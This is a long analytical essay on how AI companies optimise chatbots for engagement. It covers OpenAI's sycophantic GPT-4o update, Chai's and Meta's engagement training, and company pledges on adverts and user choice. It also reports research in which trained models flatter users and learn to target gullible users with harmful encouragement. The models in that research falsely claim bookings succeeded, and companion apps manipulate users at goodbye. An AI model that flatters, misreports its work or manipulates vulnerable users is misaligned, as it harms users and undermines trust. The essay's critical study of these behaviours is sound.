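Something like this happened at OpenAI in early 2025, when Turley was overseeing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers trained many versions in slightly different ways and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some of its users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of a version that staff came to call HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

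HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it comes across. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

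OpenAI released HH anyway, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing it on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", and complaints began right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more serious cases that users reported. In one, a person claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT expressed pride and encouragement.

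Late on Sunday, OpenAI tried to reduce the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In some cases, the model's memory of users had also made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

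Ratings had helped to make the model more flattering, and neither the A/B test nor OpenAI's other tests prevented its release. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the unease of a few experts, and it says it launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

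The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The employees who described the Slack channel say their colleagues had identified the problem. Both could be partly right, since a complaint about excessive validation is also a complaint about tone, but OpenAI's version makes the decision look easier to excuse.

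The rollback did not end the sycophancy, because OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that Altman counted among the updates that had become "too sycophant-y and annoying". GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The complaints about HH came from the company's most vocal users, while those in the A/B test had liked it, so the rollback does not prove that most people disliked HH.

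The episode is at least as consistent with an honest error as with a pretext. OpenAI's account describes people who meant no harm and took users' approval as evidence that the model was good for them. But the account leaves open Georgetown Law's questions about who authorised the release, what results would have blocked it, and whether anyone outside the company has verified the fixes. OpenAI also lists "usage patterns" among its A/B measures without explaining them. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, interprets the tests as including engagement time, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources mention users returning daily. Outsiders can't tell how much either measure counted without the internal records.

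By contrast, a proposal that would have reduced use stalled at OpenAI. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the company's safety researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this does not show that heavy use caused them. The researchers suggested encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of severe effects on some users.

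Those colleagues may have been right about the study. Still, OpenAI released HH based on an A/B test that could not detect its main fault, while doubts about the evidence helped delay the reminder. If a company regularly requires stronger evidence for changes that reduce use than for changes that increase it, revenue or growth may explain the difference. These two decisions alone cannot establish that OpenAI does this.

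### Code Orange

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and experts who compared it with GPT-4o judged it safer. The Information reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the release, and that users complained that the model's personality was colder and its abilities had improved less than they had expected.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

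Staff could meet such a target by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate, and the reported memo contained no instruction to make it more flattering. But a user who returns for praise counts toward the target as much as one who returns for better answers. Turley had also linked the safer version to weak engagement, which gave the teams a reason to look at its personality.

Altman followed in December with a "code red". He told employees that it was a critical time for ChatGPT and that OpenAI would delay other projects, including its advertising plans, to improve the product, as Fortune (2025) reported. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists the priorities as personalisation, speed, reliability and the range of questions ChatGPT could handle. OpenAI was thus willing to postpone advertising income to compete for users. The pressure was strong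 before the adverts arrived, although the company's critics sometimes treat advertising as its source.

In early 2026, OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had recovered, and credited two updates that gave the model a warmer personality and made it better at workplace tasks. They did not say how much each change contributed.

### Training for engagement on purpose

OpenAI says it tries to measure whether ChatGPT is useful, and it describes the April sycophancy as a mistake. Other developers have openly trained chatbots for engagement. Irvine and colleagues at Chai argued that a social chatbot's purpose is to entertain, and that people who enjoy a conversation will continue it and come back. They therefore used users' behaviour as an easier measure than asking people what they thought.

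The researchers first trained a chatbot on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a reward model, a program that scores replies, on records of Chai's conversations. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user wrote back and unengaging if the conversation ended there. Another counted a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. A third combined the two. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

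Over thirty days, the researchers compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model, using groups of at least 10,000 new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest people of the three. Pressing the button is a small complaint, so it is closer to a stated preference than continuing to chat is. When Chai used those complaints, conversations hardly grew longer, but twice as many extra users returned. This fits the two-selves model's prediction that session length and decisions to return can diverge. But the researchers did not measure well-being or whether users approved of the time they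 had spent, and the paper reads as an unfinished draft, with some results still marked "X%".

Meta has described a much larger effort. Its AI characters, many of which users design, appear on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports how the company refined the model behind them through fifteen versions, eight of which followed the public launch in July 2024. After each release, the team sampled new conversations and had paid annotators rank alternative replies by how engaging they were. The team trained reward models to predict these rankings, used those models to train the next version, and compared it with the previous one in a seven-day A/B test.

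Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (roughly how often people used the characters) and 19.4 percent in depth (the amount of use among people who used them at all). The exception was version 12. A reward model scored its replies above its predecessor's 70.7 percent of the time, but depth among real users fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a rate above 65 percent as a warning sign. That safeguard would not catch a model that engages people against their own interests.

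The team also found that users tended to give thumbs-up ratings at the end of a conversation, when characters were thanking them or wishing them good night. A reward model trained on those ratings learned to favour flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare to the problem at OpenAI. They therefore used the ratings only to help select training examples, not as a direct target in the final stage of training.

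Some of Meta's results support the companies' case. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 percent. Over all fifteen versions, needless refusals in samples of real conversations fell from over 20 percent to under 5, and the characters lectured people less. People who design a character presumably want it to follow their instructions, so in these respects Meta gave people more of what they asked for while engagement grew.

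Breadth also rose when Meta's model sent pictures that users had not asked for. An earlier version, which sent pictures only on request, had raised breadth by 1.7 percent. The next version also sent them whenever the model judged that they would enrich the conversation, and breadth rose by a further 2.1 percent, partly because of other improvements. Both features may please people, but Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether users were better off. Meta's tests also lasted only a week, too short to detect the slow effects that changed the results at YouTube and Facebook.

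### Models that learn whom to flatter

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on feedback could produce a model that flatters only the people who like flattery. Such a model would be harder to catch than an update that flatters everyone, which soon attracts complaints.

The researchers used simulated users because an experiment that risked manipulating real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. One language model played the users and rated the replies of another, the safety-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers then trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the cycle. The conversations included therapy-like talks, bookings, advice about risky choices and political questions.

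When harmful replies could win over every simulated user, the model learned to give such replies within a few training cycles. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users to take drugs or commit violence if they wanted to. When its booking tool failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, since the user couldn't see the error.

The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by letting only 2 percent of users reward harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the researchers replaced the hints with traits unrelated to gullibility, so any detail that distinguishes susceptible users may be enough for the model to target them.

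Feedback from users differs most from feedback from paid annotators in allowing such personalisation. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on the average person, whereas a user's messages give it information about the person rating it.

Common safeguards did not reliably help. Adding safety training data made little difference in the therapy-like conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task it led the model to switch from lying to talking people out of the trip. The original model and the one that targeted 2 percent of users did not differ on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

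Williams and colleagues also asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. They acknowledge that this written reasoning may not reflect what determines the model's output. But the result shows that training can produce a justification based on the user's good without anyone at the company having written it.

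It is unclear how far this applies to real products. The simulated users gave the feedback the researchers had designed them to give, and the advice scenarios unrealistically assumed that harmful choices would turn out well in the short term. The models were small by current standards, although the result also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to increase the harm. The researchers respond that their main result depends on only a small minority of real people rewarding bad replies, which is easy to believe.

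Since then, OpenAI's April update and Meta's findings about thumbs-up ratings have shown that feedback from real users can push models towards flattery. Neither shows a model learning to single out susceptible people. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), which studies manipulation aimed at vulnerable users, reviews other recent evidence. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people took advice from GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. The researchers had planted the objective, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training would create one, but it does suggest that users' ratings would be a poor way to detect one.

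### What carries over from feeds, and what differs

Williams and colleagues point out that developers already train recommender systems, the software behind feeds, through repeated deployment or on simulated users, and have similar incentives to satisfy users. As with feeds, a longer session with an assistant is not necessarily a better one. Some of the staff are also the same, since OpenAI hired many people from large technology companies as it grew.

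Feed software can only choose among items that already exist. If nobody has posted praise of Ruth's business plan, her feed can't show her any, but an assistant can write it on the spot. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, therefore look for dark patterns in a model's own wording. A dark pattern is a design that gets users to act against their own intentions by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. One of their categories covers replies that steer people towards "prolonged, repeated, or unintended interaction".

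Generated text is also harder to audit than a ranked feed. Milli and colleagues could compare Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one, but a generated reply has no neutral counterpart. The nearest equivalent is to compare two versions of a model, and usually only the company has both versions and the records of how people responded to them.

Ruth's feed contains many people, some of whom disagree with her or bore her, while her assistant is a single partner that always answers, which makes attachment easier. In 2024, outside testers of a new ChatGPT voice that sighed and paused for breath told it "I'll miss you" when they finished testing.

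Memory can strengthen that attachment. A feed mostly records what a person clicked and watched, while an assistant can also remember what Ruth has confided. This saves her from explaining her situation again and makes a competitor less attractive, because she would have to start over. Memory could also make the assistant more persuasive. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* cites a study in which GPT-4 became more persuasive in debates when it had personal information about its opponent, though another study found that tailoring political messages to individuals added little.

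The difference that most favours the companies is that people can tell an assistant what they want. Few social media users use ranking controls, but Ruth can type "tell me when my plans are bad", which is clearer evidence of what she wants than a year of clicks. Meta's results show that developers can train models to follow such instructions more closely. Yet if the company chooses its next version by return rates alone, a version that criticises her plans for a week and then goes back to praising them could be chosen over one that keeps doing what she asked. To prevent this, the company would have to record how often each version follows users' instructions, and be willing to release the one that follows them more often even when fewer people come back to it.

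## What have AI companies said and done in the name of user choice?

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly explained how they weigh users' requests against what keeps users coming back. These statements also serve as marketing, so they are weak evidence of motive on their own. They are more informative when compared with each company's commercial interests and later actions.

### Zuckerberg's case for trusting users

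In the April 2025 podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Zuckerberg and Patel (2025) discussed whether relationships with AI friends, therapists and partners could be healthy. Zuckerberg said that a company should keep asking that question, but that ruling things out in advance often cuts off value. He said people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives. If an outsider thinks someone's habit is bad but that person finds it really valuable, he said, "most of the time in my experience, they're right and you're wrong", and the outsider just hasn't found the framework that explains the value yet.

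The strongest form of this argument is that users know their own lives better than critics do. Ruth knows what her evenings were like before she had an assistant and what she would be doing now without it, while a critic who has never met her does not. Critics can also mistake the unfamiliar for the harmful, and Zuckerberg expects the stigma around AI companions to fade as people find words for what they get from them. If a company bans something too early, nobody learns what it would have been good for, so such mistakes are rarely discovered.

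Zuckerberg also said that the average American has fewer than three friends and would like about fifteen, and that AI will probably not replace meeting in person. If he is right, the alternative to an evening with a chatbot is often an evening alone. His figures are doubtful. The closest source 404 Media could find, in *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends*, was a 2024 survey for the therapy company Talkspace. It covered only men, who had an average of five general friends, three close friends and two best friends. But the argument depends only on many people having less company than they want.

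Zuckerberg's argument is weaker where he moves between two claims. The first infers from people's behaviour that they use what is valuable to them, while the second relies on their judgement, holding that people who *think* something is valuable are usually right. The second claim is easier to defend but covers fewer cases. Patel, who called himself "pretty libertarian" about this, doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with how much time they spend there. If they are unhappy, they agree with the critic, and deferring to their judgement would mean helping them use TikTok less. Zuckerberg replied that people have a good sense of what they want, but that doesn't help someone who wants to stop sooner than she does.

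His argument also assumes that users understand what they are using. 404 Media had just investigated chatbots that posed as therapists, lied about having licences and invented credentials on AI Studio, Meta's platform for making AI characters. A user who values such a chatbot because she believes it is qualified is mistaken, even if her approval is sincere. And if months of conversation with it have shaped her standards, the product has influenced her approval.

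The remark about frameworks makes the argument hard to test, because if a critic who sees no value in a habit has only failed to find the right framework, no observation could show that the user was wrong. Zuckerberg acknowledged that something bad happens in a product "every once in a while", but did not say how a company would recognise it if the affected users were content.

Even if users are usually right, that only means Meta should let people have companions, not that the companions should send the first message or resist a goodbye. Ruth might find either a quiet companion or a pushy one valuable, so Meta must choose between them on grounds other than her approval.

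Meta has a commercial interest in that choice. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta's free consumer AI would surely end up carrying adverts, with a paid service for people who want more computing power. By the time of the interview, Meta was training its AI characters on how engaging people found them. When The Wall Street Journal asked the company why its chatbots had sexual conversations with minors, a spokesperson accused the reporters of forcing "fringe" scenarios. Meta later closed AI Studio to minors, according to 404 Media.

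Zuckerberg may well believe what he said. His main example was people rehearsing a difficult conversation with a girlfriend or a boss, which few critics would object to. He also agreed with Patel that people wouldn't want things competing for their attention at the edge of their vision, as short videos had done in a demonstration of Meta's glasses. But a company that earns money from use has an incentive to treat use as a sign of value. Fortune (2025) reports that Justin McLeod, the chief executive of the dating app Hinge, criticised AI friends by likening them to fatty food. McLeod sells introductions to other people, so he has an interest too, but his comparison shows that the disagreement is about whether AI friends are good for people, even if people want and enjoy them.

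### What OpenAI counts as success

A little over three months after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a post about healthy use, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But OpenAI still pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

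OpenAI was open about its commercial interest. "Our goals are aligned with yours", it wrote, since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want more from it and subscribe for the long term. That is plausible for someone who needs to understand her lab results, one of the post's examples, because she finishes that task and comes back when she has another. But Ruth comes for company in the evenings, so there is no point at which she has done what she came for. Her return the next day may show that the assistant helped or that she has come to depend on it.

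OpenAI relies on flat subscriptions, so the measure it gave up, minutes of use, was the least useful to it commercially, and the one it kept, return visits, was the closest to its income. OpenAI's post may still be sincere, since a company that wanted only to help people might also prefer return visits to minutes. The post would be stronger evidence of good faith if helping users had conflicted with making money and OpenAI had chosen to help users.

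At least two of the changes OpenAI announced could shorten conversations or disappoint users. From the day of the announcement, people in long sessions saw a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break, with one button to keep chatting and another that read "This was helpful". OpenAI also said that ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave her boyfriend instead of giving her an answer, which is close to what Anderson and colleagues mean by supported agency. The reminder is much weaker than the half-hour stop that Ruth asked for, because OpenAI decides when it appears and users can dismiss it with one tap. Two months later, the Code Orange memo set a target for daily active users, which treats return visits as a goal rather than as a sign of usefulness.

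### Letting users set the personality

OpenAI appealed to choice more directly in October 2025, when Sam Altman announced that users would be able to customise how ChatGPT talks to them, with styles such as casual, friendly, full of emoji or more human-like (Shrivastava, *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*).

There are good reasons to offer such settings. A setting records what a person says she wants, she can change it back, and it doesn't affect people who prefer a plainer assistant. An update that makes the model warmer for everybody has none of these advantages. Settings also let the company learn what users like without inferring it from how often they return.

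However, OpenAI's leaders later credited a warmer personality with helping to restore ChatGPT's growth, so the company gains when people choose warmth. A tone setting can also change the substance of ChatGPT's answers. If Ruth picks a friendly style, she has not asked for praise of a bad business plan, and she may not notice if training has taught the model to combine friendliness with praise. The setting respects her choice only if OpenAI checks that a friendly ChatGPT is as willing to point out a flaw as a blunt one. Controls that turn warmth down as easily as up would be further evidence that OpenAI cares about user choice and not just about promoting warmth.

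### The adult mode that did not arrive

Altman's October announcement also covered erotica for verified adults. He wrote on X that OpenAI was confident it could keep explicit conversations away from minors, and he cited a principle to "treat adult users like adults" (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December.

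Altman's argument for allowing erotica is an argument against paternalism. If an adult wants to write erotica with a chatbot and nobody else comes to harm, a company that refuses for her own good is overruling her about her private life. Altman added that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world". But according to a Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, he also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue. He had not warned his staff about the post, and OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on well-being only hours before it.

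After Altman's "code red" in December, the launch of ChatGPT's erotica feature slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In January, OpenAI began using software worldwide to predict whether an account belongs to a minor. It also briefed its advisory council on the feature. All eight members opposed it, though the company had already told them it would go ahead. They warned that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to people who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

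Some employees also warned that adult mode could lead to compulsive use, draw users towards more extreme material and displace real relationships. Others doubted that it fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity, according to AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Ryan Beiermeister, vice president of product policy, spoke out against it, and OpenAI later fired her. The company says it did so because of a sex discrimination case against her, not her views on adult mode. She denies the allegation, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

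OpenAI's age prediction made errors in both directions. At one point it misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With some 100 million underage users a week, that rate would let in around 12 million. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports OpenAI's response that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. Some adults also complained that ChatGPT had classed them as teenagers. A stricter threshold would keep out more minors but treat more adults like children, so the principle of treating adults like adults depends on accurate age prediction, which OpenAI had not achieved.

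In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of ChatGPT's Adult Mode again, this time without a new date. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, a spokesperson said the company still believed in treating adults like adults, but that work on ChatGPT's intelligence, personality and personalisation, and on making it more proactive, was a "higher priority for more users".

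Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely. The company now said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The Next Web's summary of the report adds that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that engineers found hard to filter, and that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for "relatively small upside". OpenAI's statement mentioned neither problem. In September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

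Of the objections, only the worry about adults' emotional dependence is paternalistic, and OpenAI might have met part of it by telling adults about the risk and letting them decide. Keeping minors out and refusing to generate illegal material are both compatible with treating adults like adults, and investors' worries about reputation are a matter of self-protection.

One reading of the hold is that OpenAI kept its principle but admitted it could not yet apply it safely. It gave up some income, and it had good reasons to wait. A less flattering reading also fits. Altman announced the principle when he expected growth from it, before OpenAI had solved the problems, and the company persisted after its own advisers objected unanimously. It stopped once investors had questioned the payoff. The Next Web thinks the investors' objection may have been decisive, but the reporting doesn't establish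 this. Safety and commercial caution both favoured stopping in March, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more.

OpenAI postponed erotica pending research on emotional attachment. In the same month, it prioritised a better personality, more personalisation and a more proactive assistant, all of which can also increase attachment. An assistant that writes first, as Ruth asked hers to do, may create a stronger bond than an explicit story. There are innocent explanations, since most people use these features for ordinary purposes and erotica carries legal and reputational risks that a friendly reminder does not. Still, if attachment were OpenAI's main concern, it would probably have sought similar evidence about these features too.

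### Adverts in ChatGPT

When OpenAI turned to advertising, it made promises that would limit how far it pursues engagement. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) lists five principles: adverts support the mission of wider access; they do not influence answers; advertisers never see conversations; users can turn off personalised adverts and always have a way to avoid adverts altogether; and OpenAI does not optimise for time spent, and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

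The promise about time matters more here than it did in August 2025, because a company that shows adverts can earn from longer sessions. But OpenAI still did not promise to stop optimising for return visits, and each visit is another opportunity to show an advert.

OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses adverts based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with adverts. It labels adverts, keeps them separate from the answer, and excludes sensitive topics such as mental health. People on the free tier can opt out of adverts if they accept fewer free messages a day. This is a real choice, but the people least able to pay for a subscription are the most likely to accept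 adverts to keep their messages.

In late March, OpenAI reported that adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. It has not explained how it measures trust, and low dismissal rates are weak evidence that people are content, since few social media users changed their feed settings either. By August, OpenAI had launched adverts in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas* reports that OpenAI's advertising reached an annual rate of $1 billion in less than 200 days, and that Altman had called adverts a "last resort" in 2024.

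Altman defends OpenAI's adverts by appealing to autonomy. AIChief quotes his reply to criticism from Anthropic, in which he said that everyone deserves to use AI and that free "access creates agency". He has a point, because a person who can't afford any assistant can't choose between them. Whether that access justifies the adverts depends on whether OpenAI keeps them from affecting the answers.

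### Anthropic's standard for engagement

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has gone furthest in writing down what it means by acceptable engagement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character and values the company tries to give Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid flattering people or fostering excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not because they feel a compulsion.

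This turns reflective endorsement into an instruction to a model. In one of the document's examples, a person asks for some code and may not want to learn how to write it. Her reliance is fine unless she has said she wants to improve. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. With Ruth, that might mean talking to her in the evening and also taking an interest in the people she has met in town.

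The constitution also warns against paternalism, telling Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, to respect their right to make decisions within their own lives, and to avoid moralising. Respecting people's choices can conflict with protecting their interests. If Ruth says her evenings are exactly what she wants and Claude infers that they are not in her interest, Claude has to decide how much weight to give its own inference, which may be wrong. Anthropic accepts this drawback of its approach. It generally prefers cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, and concedes that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. A rule such as "never message first" would be cruder, but outsiders could tell when Claude broke it.

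In February 2026, Anthropic promised in a post called *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would carry no adverts and no product placements that users had not asked for. It gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts would explore the causes, while one with adverts would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even adverts kept separate from the answers would create an incentive to increase time spent and return visits. Neither is necessarily a sign of real help, it said, which contradicts OpenAI's view of return visits.

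Anthropic's analysis of adverts is sound, but they are not the only reason to want more use. Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that customers who pay by usage brought in $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of this comes from businesses that build Claude into their own products, and their bills rise with use. If one of those products were a companion app, Anthropic would earn more the longer its users talked. Subscribers who reach their limits can also pay for more. The pledge removes one incentive to increase engagement and leaves others in place, though a business running an extra coding job is very different from Ruth spending an extra hour of her evening with an AI.

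### Principles as marketing

Anthropic announced its pledge to keep Claude ad-free alongside a Super Bowl commercial mocking chatbots that carry adverts. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) suggested that the issue could become the key difference between AI brands. CHIP's *Anthropic mówi „nie” reklamom w Claude AI* (2026), a sceptical article in a Polish technology magazine, pointed out that Anthropic was giving up less advertising income than OpenAI would have, because Claude had far fewer consumers than ChatGPT, which had roughly 800 million weekly users. Anthropic spent $147 million on its own advertising in 2025, up from $33 million the year before.

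A promise that helps sell a product can still be sincere, and publicity makes it harder to break. Anthropic left open the possibility of revisiting the policy, but said it would be transparent about its reasons if it needed to do so. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 contained no advertising business. The filing is better evidence than a blog post because a company can face legal liability for misleading investors.

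Digiday doubts that Anthropic's policy against adverts will survive now that the company's shares trade publicly. Netflix rejected adverts for years, then introduced them in 2022 after losing subscribers. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, and it pays to serve free users who may never subscribe. It also plans features that help people find and buy products, and the advertising expert Shirley Marschall expects retailers to offer money for a place in those recommendations. These are reasons to watch the company, but they don't show that it has broken its commitment.

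Outsiders have checked few of these commitments. In *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues criticise *Claude's Constitution* for leaving its ethical terms undefined and recommend anchoring them in human rights law, but they did not test how Claude behaves. Anthropic has committed to reporting where the model departs from the constitution, for example in the system cards it publishes with new models. For OpenAI, the closest to an independent test concerns a different product, ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that its safeguards did not work as promised, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

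Anyone can check whether Claude shows adverts, but outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI's teams optimise for time spent, or whether a rise in return visits makes Anthropic more likely to choose one version of Claude over another. To verify the companies' promises on these points, an auditor would need the criteria each company uses to choose between versions of its model, and the results for the versions it rejected.

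## Does continued use show that people value what they get?

OpenAI takes a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, and Zuckerberg expects people to be right about what they find valuable. Usage records alone cannot test either view. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments that randomly assign people different versions of an AI system and measure outcomes besides use, such as whether people enjoyed a conversation, missed it afterwards, or felt better a month later. In most of these experiments, use carries some information about value, but not enough for a company to rely on it alone.

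### Staying after saying goodbye

If Ruth types that she is going to bed and then keeps chatting, her behaviour conflicts with her stated preference. Goodbyes are therefore a good place to check whether people stay because they are enjoying themselves.

Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of a Harvard webinar, describes research by Julian De Freitas and colleagues on how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. The researchers first audited six apps. They had a GPT model chat with each app for four exchanges and then send an ordinary farewell, and they recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two people then checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that the user would miss something, or having a character grab the user's arm.

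The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai. Flourish, an app designed for mental health, sent none. The average is 37 percent for the first five apps and 31 percent for all six. The researchers have also described the share as "nearly half", which their counts don't support. The 2026 summary gives "over one-third".

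The audit shows how the apps behave by default, but not why. Chai's researchers have openly trained chatbots to prolong conversations, yet Chai had the lowest share of clingy replies among the five, so training for engagement does not necessarily make a chatbot clingy when users say goodbye. These replies may also come from the way a character is written, or from fiction in the training data.

To test the effect of such replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for fifteen minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie responded either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

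| Jessie's response to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics prolonged the conversation, the most effective by 82 seconds. The researchers report up to a 14-fold increase in messages, but that figure is so large mainly because people who received a neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing.

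The researchers also asked participants how they had felt just after the reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra use. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry participants sent short retorts. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as they might have with a person.

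Another experiment, with 1,160 Americans, again compared the hint with a neutral goodbye. After a fifteen-minute chat, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale but barely changed enjoyment (57 compared with 58). The hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a bond with Jessie.

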